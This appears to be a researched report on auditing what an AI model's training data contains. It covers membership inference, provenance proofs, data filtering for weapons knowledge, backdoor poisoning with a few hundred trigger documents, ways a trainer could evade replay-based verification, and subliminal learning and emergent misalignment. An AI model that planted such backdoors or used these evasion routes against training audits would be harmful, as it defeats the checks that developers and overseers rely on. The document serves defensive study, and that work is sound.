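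Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, the probability that a random training item looks more suspicious than a random control item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark from October that matches training and control items on three characteristics, reports a best AUC of 0.68. Tests on fine-tuned models do much better, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025).

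If a test has an AUC of 0.68, a negative result for a single document is almost no evidence that the document was absent from the training data. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of control items finds only about 16% of training items. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.95, or 0.88, which raises a 50% prior probability that the document was absent to 53%.

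It can also be unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited copy of a training text may no longer match the original but still contain its sensitive content.

### Controls that differ from the suspects

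Several earlier tests seemed to do much better. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the tests' success could have come from differences between the training items and the controls. They built "blind" classifiers that use only the texts and never query a model. These classifiers beat the best published tests on all eight datasets they examined. The table shows five of the eight.

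| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Training items found by the best published test | Found by a blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, two adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

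In WikiMIA, the training items are pages about events before 2017, and the controls are pages about events after the start of 2023. Looking for the latest date in each text found 52.3% of the training items. The books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by year of publication, but Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its prefaces, so links ended in ".htm" for older uploads and ".html" for newer ones. In LAION-MI, the control captions had been translated into English, which removed stray Russian letters that the training captions still contained.

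A mismatch can also hide real training items. If the suspect documents are specialist chemistry and the controls are popular science, the difference in subject may make the suspect documents look hard to predict even though the model trained on them. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that they were not in the training data.

Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger pool, so that the rest of the pool can serve as controls. The makers of a new test set could similarly write 2,000 questions and publish a random 1,000. Another safeguard is to repeat the comparison on a model that cannot have trained on the suspect items. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this and counts only the accuracy above this "blind" model's.

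### Pooling items and limiting false identifications

A weak signal from each item can add up over a whole dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Pratyush Maini and others with turning this into a test of whether a model trained on a dataset. If the scores follow bell curves, as before, an AUC of 0.68 means that training items score about 0.66 standard deviations higher than controls on average. With 100 suspect items and 100 controls, that difference is more than four standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

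Pooling also magnifies any mismatch between the suspects and the controls. If the suspects score 0.3 standard deviations higher only because their topics differ, the same comparison gives a difference of two standard errors. If only five of the 100 suspects were in the training data, the expected difference is about a quarter of a standard error, so the auditor would almost certainly miss them.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists probable training items and limits the expected share of false ones. The method compares each candidate with the controls. If a candidate looks more like a training item than any of 99 controls, its p-value is 1/100. Among 1,000 candidates, at most about ten would be expected to get a p-value that low by chance. If 200 candidates have one, about 5% of them are false. The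 method estimates how many candidates are real training items, adjusts for that estimate, and picks the cutoff that keeps the expected share of false items below a chosen target. On WikiMIA with a target of 5%, the actual share was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

The guarantee holds only if the controls were not in the training data and come from the same distribution as the candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts written after the model's cutoff date as controls, but this would bring back the mismatch in WikiMIA if the candidates are older. The guarantee also limits only how many items are wrongly listed as training data, not how many training items are missed. In one experiment, the method missed 14% of the training items even though the researchers allowed half the list to be wrong. An empty list therefore doesn't prove that none of the candidates were in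 the training data.

### The ordering test

For a published test set, the same questions in a different order are nearly perfect controls. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. If the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which.

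An auditor can divide the test set into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions. For each block, the auditor calculates the probability the model assigns to the published order and subtracts the average for many random shuffles. A standard statistical test then shows whether the average difference is above zero. This requires access to the model's probabilities but not to its weights or training data.

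To see what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data containing ten test sets they had planted. The p-values were below one in ten billion for the seven test sets planted at least ten times, but the three planted once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which are not statistically significant. In another experiment, the test began to detect some test sets at two copies and became reliable at about four.

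They then tested four public models on eight test sets and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a science exam. They report 38 results, including those for a control model. If all 38 were independent and there were no contamination, at least one p-value would be that low about 4% of the time. They conclude that the models are unlikely to have trained on most of the test sets more than 2 to 10 times. This is reasonable, but the models could still have trained on every test set once.

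The paper cites earlier work in which a single copy barely affected scores, so the cases the test misses may not matter much for benchmark results. But the test assumes that the published order is random, and numbered or duplicated questions violate this assumption. The paper leaves out 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on MMLU. If the corpus held each question on a separate page, or held reworded versions, training on it would not make the model favor the published order. The test also wouldn't work for weapons protocols, which have no published order.

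### Marker strings

The makers of a test set can also plant a string for the model to memorise. A developer can search a corpus for the marker in the *SITO* files, for example, and an outsider could check whether a trained model has memorised such a string. Suppose the makers generate 1,000 random strings in the same way, publish one with the test and keep the other 999 secret as controls. A model that has never trained on the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability. Oren and colleagues describe work from 2019 in which Nicholas Carlini and others similarly compared a target sequence with random ones.

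If the published string doesn't stand out, the model may still have been trained on the test. The string may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it, or someone may have copied the questions to another site without the string. A developer could also strip the string from the data and keep the questions. To know how reliable a negative result is, the tester would have to plant such strings in a comparable model's training data and measure how often the check detects them.

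### Searching a model for a secret

A more direct test is to try to make the model repeat the item. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often such a search fails. They fine-tuned versions of two Qwen3 models on invented 16-character secrets and trained them to refuse requests for those secrets. For each secret, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the user's claimed role. They tested 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, running all 4,096 prompts on each pair.

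In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt recovered the secret. One such prompt refutes a claim that the model does not leak, and anyone can check it by running it again. If a search finds no leak, untried prompts might still leak. For the 30 leaking pairs, 256 randomly chosen prompts would miss every leak about 41% of the time. Where only one of the 4,096 prompts worked, a tester would need to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

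The 18 pairs that never leaked matter most for claims about data, because those models had also trained on the secrets. Running all 4,096 prompts therefore found nothing in 37.5% of the cases where the training data contained the secret. It also found nothing in all 16 checks on models without planted secrets. The likelihood ratio for a clean result (secret present versus absent) is therefore roughly 0.38, or 0.63 with only 256 random prompts. These ratios would differ for models that had not learned to refuse.

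A complete check also covers only the prompts on its list. A search with other prompts recovered one of the secrets that the 4,096 prompts had missed. One of the 4,096 also recovered that secret when the software processed prompts in groups of eight, but not when it processed them one at a time.

Feng and Stiller prove that certifying that no prompt up to a given length makes a model leak is co-NP-complete, even if the model's replies involve no randomness. If NP ≠ co-NP, as is widely believed, then the absence of leaks, unlike the presence of one, has no general kind of short certificate that a verifier could check quickly. They also give a fast method for some simplified models, and a trusted output filter can guarantee that a model never reveals a listed secret. But a developer could add that filter to a model trained on the secret, so proving that a model cannot leak something does not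 prove that its training data lacked it.

### Supervised access

Another option is to let outsiders search the corpus without seeing it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data. EleutherAI acted as custodian of a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the aim was to find out whether an evaluator could check for dangerous biological knowledge without direct access to the data.

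The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. She wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it. The custodian reviewed the code, ran it on the real data, inspected the results and released a summary. The evaluator never saw the documents. The search looked for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and ranked documents by how prominently the search term appeared. The UK AI Safety Institute had supplied some documents known to be about these agents, so the partners could measure how many of them the search found.

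| Search term | Flagged documents that were correct | Known documents found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

EleutherAI writes that the purpose of the search was to find out whether the data contained the agents, not to retrieve every document. The search is good enough to show that they are present, but its reliability in showing that they are absent depends on how many documents there are to find. If the dataset held one document about influenza, the search would miss it 43% of the time. If it held five and the search missed each independently, it would miss all five only about 1.5% of the time. However, many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, so the misses were probably not independent.

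The evaluator has to trust that the custodian searches the full dataset the model trained on, runs the approved code unchanged, and reports the results honestly. The custodian can also refuse a search that would be embarrassing, though the evaluator would know about the refusal. EleutherAI's list of future work includes how to assure evaluators that the search ran as specified and on the promised data.

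### Proving that an item is not on a list

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A developer can commit to a list of documents by publishing a short number that fixes the whole list without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash tree (or Merkle tree). The developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes, and hashes neighbouring pairs together. She repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root, and publishes it. Changing any document would change the root.

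Suppose the list has eight documents with the hashes 08, 17, 31, 46, 52, 60, 77 and 93 (real ones are far longer). An outsider wants to know whether it includes a document whose hash is 38. The developer shows him 31 and 46, the combined hash of 08 and 17, and the combined hash of the last four. He combines them and gets the published root, which proves that 31 and 46 are next to each other on the list. Because the list is sorted, 38 would be between them, so the document is not there. For the invented corpus of 100 million documents, such a proof takes less than two kilobytes.

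The proof fails if the list isn't sorted, because a dishonest developer could put 38 at the end. Someone must check the order of the whole list, or the developer must use a larger tree in which every possible hash has its own fixed place, and prove that the place for 38 is empty.

Even a valid proof rules out only an exact copy, as with any search by cryptographic hash. Committing to every run of ten words instead of every document would also catch partial copies, but not paraphrases.

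The developer could also commit to a clean list and then train the model on other data. The root fixes what is on the list, but it is no evidence that the developer trained the model only on that list.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that ties the data to the training. A model learns in a long series of updates. In each one, the training program takes the model's current parameters, the optimizer's state (such as running averages from earlier updates) and a batch of data, and calculates new parameters and a new state. A second program runs alongside and keeps a record of each update:

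1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and state.
3. It calculates a pseudo-random number from the record, which decides whether to check this update. The trainer has already committed to the result by then, so he cannot cheat only where nobody will check.
4. If the number selects the update, which happens about 1% of the time, the program restores the old parameters and state, runs the declared calculation again and compares the results.

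Each record contains a hash of the previous one and a signature from a key that the program uses only once, so nobody can later alter a record without breaking the chain. Each update must also begin with the parameters and state that the previous update produced. To limit computation, the program fingerprints the parameters by multiplying them by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. A verifier can later compute the same fingerprint for the finished model to check that it belongs to the record.

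The record also holds a hash of every run of tokens of a chosen length in every batch. To check whether a test question was in the training data, the verifier hashes the question's runs of that length and looks for those hashes in the record. A match indicates that the question was included. If there is no match, the declared batches did not contain those runs word for word. The verifier can rule out test questions this way with only the record and the model's weights, but she also needs the data to check the full training dataset.

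The random replays are there to catch data that the trainer did not declare. If a replay always exposes a false update, the chance that a cheat escapes depends on how many updates it affects:

| Updates with undeclared data | Probability that no replay catches one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 299 | 5% |

Liu and Sharma report nearly certain detection for amounts of undeclared data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model, but they spread the data evenly over the training run. A trainer who put one weapons protocol, or a whole batch of them, into a single update would almost certainly escape detection. Replaying 10% of updates would lower the number of updates that must contain undeclared data for a 95% chance of detection from 299 to 29, but it would take more compute.

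A trainer might also alter the parameters without changing the fingerprint. The mathematical guarantee against this is much weaker, because a replay then compares only one randomly chosen parameter. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, but the fingerprint detected every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model on two processors took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. They call it the first such system to run at this scale with a practical overhead. The largest commercial models are far bigger and need thousands of processors, and the system has not yet been shown to work at that scale.

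The guarantees also assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify the deliberately obscured software that contains the fast version of the recording program, even though it runs on his own machines. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed, but they did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is weak evidence that a determined company would fail too.

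The record also begins with the trainer's starting parameters. The verifier receives a copy of them, but she could not tell from them whether the model had already trained on weapons text. Generating random starting parameters jointly would solve this problem, except for developers who build on an existing model.

Finally, the trainer must not be able to discard a failed run and try again. Under the rules, an abandoned run counts as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical, since a cheater would need about 100 full training runs on average. By the arithmetic above, that figure holds only if the cheat affects about 458 updates. A cheat that affects ten updates would succeed on the first attempt nine times out of ten.

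### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Applied to training, it can show that a model resulted from the declared procedure and a committed dataset, while the data and the parameters stay secret. The proof covers every update, so a single undeclared batch would invalidate it. The verifier relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, not on obscured software on the trainer's machine.

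The difficulty is the computing time. Liu and Sharma, who are promoting a rival method, cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need up to 200 seconds per update, and 100,000 updates would take up to 230 days. Dedicated hardware might shorten this. A 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and others is titled "Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible", but Liu and Sharma describe work of this kind as formal sketches.

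A developer could combine the two methods by using a hash tree for the data and random replays for the training, with zero-knowledge proofs only for small steps such as deciding which updates to replay. Liu and Sharma already allow for a slower version of their recording program that proves its own work in this way.

### Named items and properties

All these proofs, like a search for listed images, exclude only specific items that somebody can name. To exclude weapons-relevant text in general, a verifier needs a detector to identify it.

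In principle, a developer could run a detector over the committed data and prove cryptographically that the detector flagged nothing. The developer and an outside verifier would first have to agree on the detector, because the developer might pick one that misses harmful content in the corpus, and the verifier might pick one that flags ordinary chemistry lessons. If they publish the detector before the developer commits to the data, the developer can reword documents until they pass.

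The proof would then show that the detector ran correctly on the right data, but the detector's recall would still limit how strong the evidence is. A detector that recognises 57% of instances, as the search for influenza did, would miss a single instance 43% of the time. Even a flawless proof that it found nothing would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.43 at best, comparing one instance with none.

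## If the instances are absent, is their effect on the model absent too?

A developer who removes every weapons protocol from her corpus may still end up with a model that can help someone build a weapon, because what a model can do depends on how it learns as well as on what the corpus contains. The most direct way to check is to train two models from scratch, one with the suspect documents and one without, and compare them. Two groups published experiments of this kind in August 2025.

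### Training with and without the documents

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained such pairs of models, adding examples from a larger pool to the filtered data so that both models trained on the same number. They tested both on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related knowledge, whose biology part is the public exam described earlier. The model trained on unfiltered data answered 33.7% of the questions correctly, and the model trained on filtered data answered 30.8% correctly. Random guessing gets 25%, so filtering cut the score above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

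The remaining 5.8 points could come from weapons documents that the classifier missed, from harmless documents that teach related science, or from questions that a model can answer without the relevant knowledge. The experiment can't separate these causes, because nobody estimated how many instances the classifier let through. The last cause is a real possibility, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP.

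The Anthropic experiment also gives a reason to distrust a filter's score on a test collection. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Their high-compute classifier scored 0.96 on these documents and their low-compute one scored 0.94. Both scores are F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. But when they filtered real data with the low-compute classifier followed by the high-compute one, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones.

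O'Brien and colleagues got a clearer result with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter, the term list described earlier, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. In a weaker version, a classifier decided which of the documents flagged by the list to remove in the final phase, and 4.96% were removed there.

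One version of the exam left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, to stop models from scoring by guesswork. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without comparing it to the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text of the kind the filter removes. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology. This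 fits the idea that safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge the model still has.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP paper reports that its questions and documents, which are harmless by design, cost over $200,000, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise.

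Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. A user who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. But showing that a corpus is clean doesn't show what a model trained on it can do with a search engine.

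### A filter that worked despite its misses

The filter in that experiment almost certainly missed many instances. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives its recall as 98% and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are instances, as 44%. If both rates held for the whole corpus of 410 million documents, the filter removed about 15 million instances and missed about 310,000. The true number missed is probably much smaller, because instances are rarer on the web than in labelled collections, which lowers the precision. Even if it was a hundred times smaller, the models would still have trained on about 3,000 documents containing knowledge that they then failed to show in the exam.

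So the models could be ignorant, as far as this exam can measure, even if the corpus still contained instances. Other experiments suggest there are limits to how many instances can remain without affecting the model. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish stories. The benefit dropped quickly when even a small share of those stories stayed in. If half of the 1.2 billion training tokens were Spanish, missing 1% of the Spanish tokens would still leave six million, about as much text as fifty novels.

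*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) extended the work on filtering to medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The study trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest ones scored around chance on two medical exams after filtering. Removing whole medical documents left the largest models predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens lowered that fraction to 1/7,000. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

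They also added random errors to the filter's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though each further increase had a smaller effect. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text. This worked in their experiments if the model was large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

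These results seem to leave less room for error than the result from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, perhaps partly because of how they were measured. Both studies of errors measured how well a model predicts text, which can reveal slight gains in knowledge that a multiple-choice exam would miss. All of these models are also small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses, in which case filtering would stop improving with model size and start to get worse.

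It also matters whether the filter checks whole documents or the sentences and phrases within them. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from a corpus of English documents, a few of which contained a French phrase or sentence. Someone who classified each document by its main language could have said truthfully that the corpus contained no French documents.

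Shilov and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on catching every instance. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and let documents labelled as being about it change only that part. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. Unlabelled documents about the subject also change mainly the reserved part, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from them. In the experiment with Spanish stories, this kept out more Spanish than filtering did at every error rate above zero, but it made the model's English somewhat worse. The largest model they tried had only 254 million parameters. If the method works in much larger models, a model could lack a property even though its developer knows that the corpus contains instances of it.

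### How few documents can be enough

For some properties, a few hundred documents are enough to affect the model, whatever the size of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and ran each combination three times. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text.

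The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
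| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The threshold for making a model produce gibberish lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but 250 is not a general threshold for harm. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without further training. A more complex behaviour might need more documents. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally add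 afterwards, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

For claims about datasets, the more important result is that the effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. A rate below one instance per million documents allows up to 99 in the invented corpus, about the number that failed to produce the effect, but up to 999 in a corpus ten times as large, so the same rate could be safe for the first and unsafe for the second. Ruling out 100 planted documents in the invented corpus would take about 2.95 million clean readings, compared with 1.19 million for ruling out 250.

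The contrast with biology knowledge probably comes from what the instances teach. All 250 planted documents teach the same short lesson, and the trigger appears nowhere else, so no clean document contradicts it. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts and techniques, and a document that teaches one of them usually leaves out the rest. A filter that catches 98% of virology papers therefore removes most of what the model would have learned, while one that catches 98% of 20,000 planted documents leaves 400, which would have been more than enough to teach the lesson in this experiment.

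An adversary can also write documents to evade the filter, in which case 98% recall on ordinary documents doesn't indicate how many of the planted ones the filter will catch. So a developer should decide how many instances to tolerate based on the property, and for hidden behaviours that number must be very low.

### A trait in a list of numbers

So far the model has acquired the property from instances, even if only from a few. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported that a model could also acquire a trait from data in which no item shows any sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

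1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that refers to the trait or contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on what is left. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
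5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

A control student, fine-tuned on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction, shows whether training on numbers alone changes a model's favourite animal. Any difference between the two students must come from the teacher's trait or from chance. The original study found such differences for favourite animals and for a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, and it used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

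The differences can be large. In one of the new tests by van der Weijden and colleagues, the teacher's favourite politician was Donald Trump. The student trained on the teacher's numbers named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

Nobody would find the trait by reading the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from the control sequences, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A single sequence therefore reveals almost nothing, but the collection may reveal more, as with membership inference. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average scores of 10,000 sequences from each group would differ by more than seven standard errors. To make this comparison, an auditor would need control sequences from the same model without the trait, and she could not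 identify the trait from the result.

### Why the shared starting point matters

The students in these experiments start as copies of the model that the teacher came from, and the numbers pass on the teacher's trait only to students that start from that model. One proposed explanation is that some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as "087" slightly more likely. A student that learns to produce more such numbers then also becomes more likely to produce "owl". In a model with different links, the same numbers would be linked to other words or to none.

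*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related account based on steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to make it express a trait. If adding the vector for a trait makes a model better at predicting the teacher's number sequences, then training on those sequences should push the student in the direction of the vector. This worked reliably when the vector and the sequences came from the same model and less well when they came from different ones. The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer these animals, and students trained on number sequences did not pick up those preferences either.

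A developer who trains on text from an unrelated model therefore has less reason to worry. But developers often use their own earlier models to write training data for new ones, and two models from the same company may well share a starting point. Few experiments have tested closely related models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studies how training on one trait affects others, also uses teachers and students from the same checkpoint and leaves transfer between different models to later work.

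### Follow-ups and failures

The effect is real but uneven. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in two open models, Qwen and Gemma, but found almost none in a third, Ministral. Even in Qwen, student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored those animals. Traits transferred more weakly through chess moves than through numbers. Single digits transferred traits more strongly than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal. Nobody can yet predict well from the data alone whether a trait will transfer.

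*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a model that uses fewer computing resources, because the developer trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's weights. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks, less at low and high ones, and not at all when they trained all the weights. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1 in any test.

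The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt. When they then asked about its favourite animal, the answers depended on the prompt:

| System prompt during the question | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| The one from training | 50.4% |
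| None | 12.9% |
| One that calls the model ChatGPT | 19.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is a poor explanation for traits that a model might acquire in pretraining, where developers train all the weights. They don't rule it out for fine-tuning, since many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. The strongest and most consistent effects in the original study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose its method and no longer offers those models for fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation holds there. Nief and colleagues also cite later work that got more consistent transfer by using a trained steering vector to give the teacher its trait. A trait that appears only under one system prompt is also easier to miss when testing the model.

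They also describe a study by Simon Schrodi and others, which found the signal in the few places where the teacher with the trait would choose a different token from the teacher without it. Leaving those tokens out of training removed the effect. This is a possible defence for a developer who made the data herself and can run both versions of the teacher, but not for someone who receives only the finished dataset.

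### Harmless items that teach something together

Subliminal learning depends on a teacher model that has the trait. Other experiments have no such teacher, and anyone can read what the training items mean, but the model learns something broader from them than any single item contains.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nief and colleagues, later work found the same effect across several model families and sizes. The insecure code examples are not quite harmless, since a security expert would object to them, but a filter for hostile or deceptive text would have passed them all.

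In a later study by the same group, every item was innocent. Models fine-tuned on old-fashioned names for birds sometimes took on the persona of someone from the period when people used those names. A reader who checked the list for statements about history, politics or the speaker's identity would find none. The property belongs to the list as a whole, because the names suggest a speaker from another time only when there are hundreds of them.

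A model can similarly combine separate facts into one that the corpus never states. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and others fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and cities it knew. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no training example did. They also found that models often fail at this kind of inference, particularly smaller ones. A developer might remove every complete weapons protocol from a corpus but leave the separate steps in a hundred legitimate papers, and a capable model might put them together. None of the filtering experiments tested this directly. The biology results are some reassurance for models of that size, since the models did badly on the exam even though the filters left a great deal of general science in the corpus.

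The choice of training examples can also affect a model, even when each example is genuine and unaltered. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* cites 2026 work in which a hidden trait passed to a model this way. Souly and colleagues mention another method that taught models set responses to certain prompts, although those prompts never appeared in the training data. They conclude that filtering alone may not rule out backdoors.

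The training on murder mysteries is a milder example, since it raised the model's scores on mysteries it had never seen. A model learns patterns across items, so a check of each item on its own can be correct about every item and still miss what the model will learn.

Filtering may also work less well for attitudes and habits than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic text from the training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggested that a model needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this applies to propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can comply with a dangerous request without ever having read an insult, but it can't provide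 a protocol that it has never seen and can't work out. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but few experiments have tested it.

A model can still recognise a subject that was removed from its training data, but how the developer removed it matters. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data they had stripped of medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model whose training data they had filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

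### A claim about the dataset and a claim about the model

A developer who says that her corpus contains no weapons protocols is making a claim about the corpus, not the model. If the corpus contains none, her claim is true even if the model loves owls or gives dangerous advice. For some properties, whether the corpus contains instances is all that matters. For example, copying an illegal image into a dataset is a crime whatever the model learns from it.

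For weapons knowledge, however, people almost always care about the corpus because of what it implies about the model. That inference also assumes that the model could have learned the property only from instances of it. The evidence for this assumption is fairly good for specialised facts, at least in models of a few billion parameters, but poor for preferences, personas and general attitudes, which models have picked up from training on code, bird names and random numbers.

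A developer who wants to draw the conclusion about the model should therefore test the model as well. The experiments described here suggest which tests she needs:

| How the model could have the property | Test |
|---|---|
| It learned from missed instances or from related harmless text | Compare it with a twin trained on unfiltered data, using questions that reward no guessing tricks |
| It can learn quickly from a little further training | Fine-tune both twins on relevant text and compare how much each one needs |
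| It can use information that a user supplies | Ask the questions again with the relevant passage in the prompt |
| It picked up a trait from another model's output or from a pattern across items | Test for traits unrelated to the training task, under the system prompt from training and under others |
| Planted documents tied the behaviour to a trigger | Search for triggers, though no search can cover every phrase |

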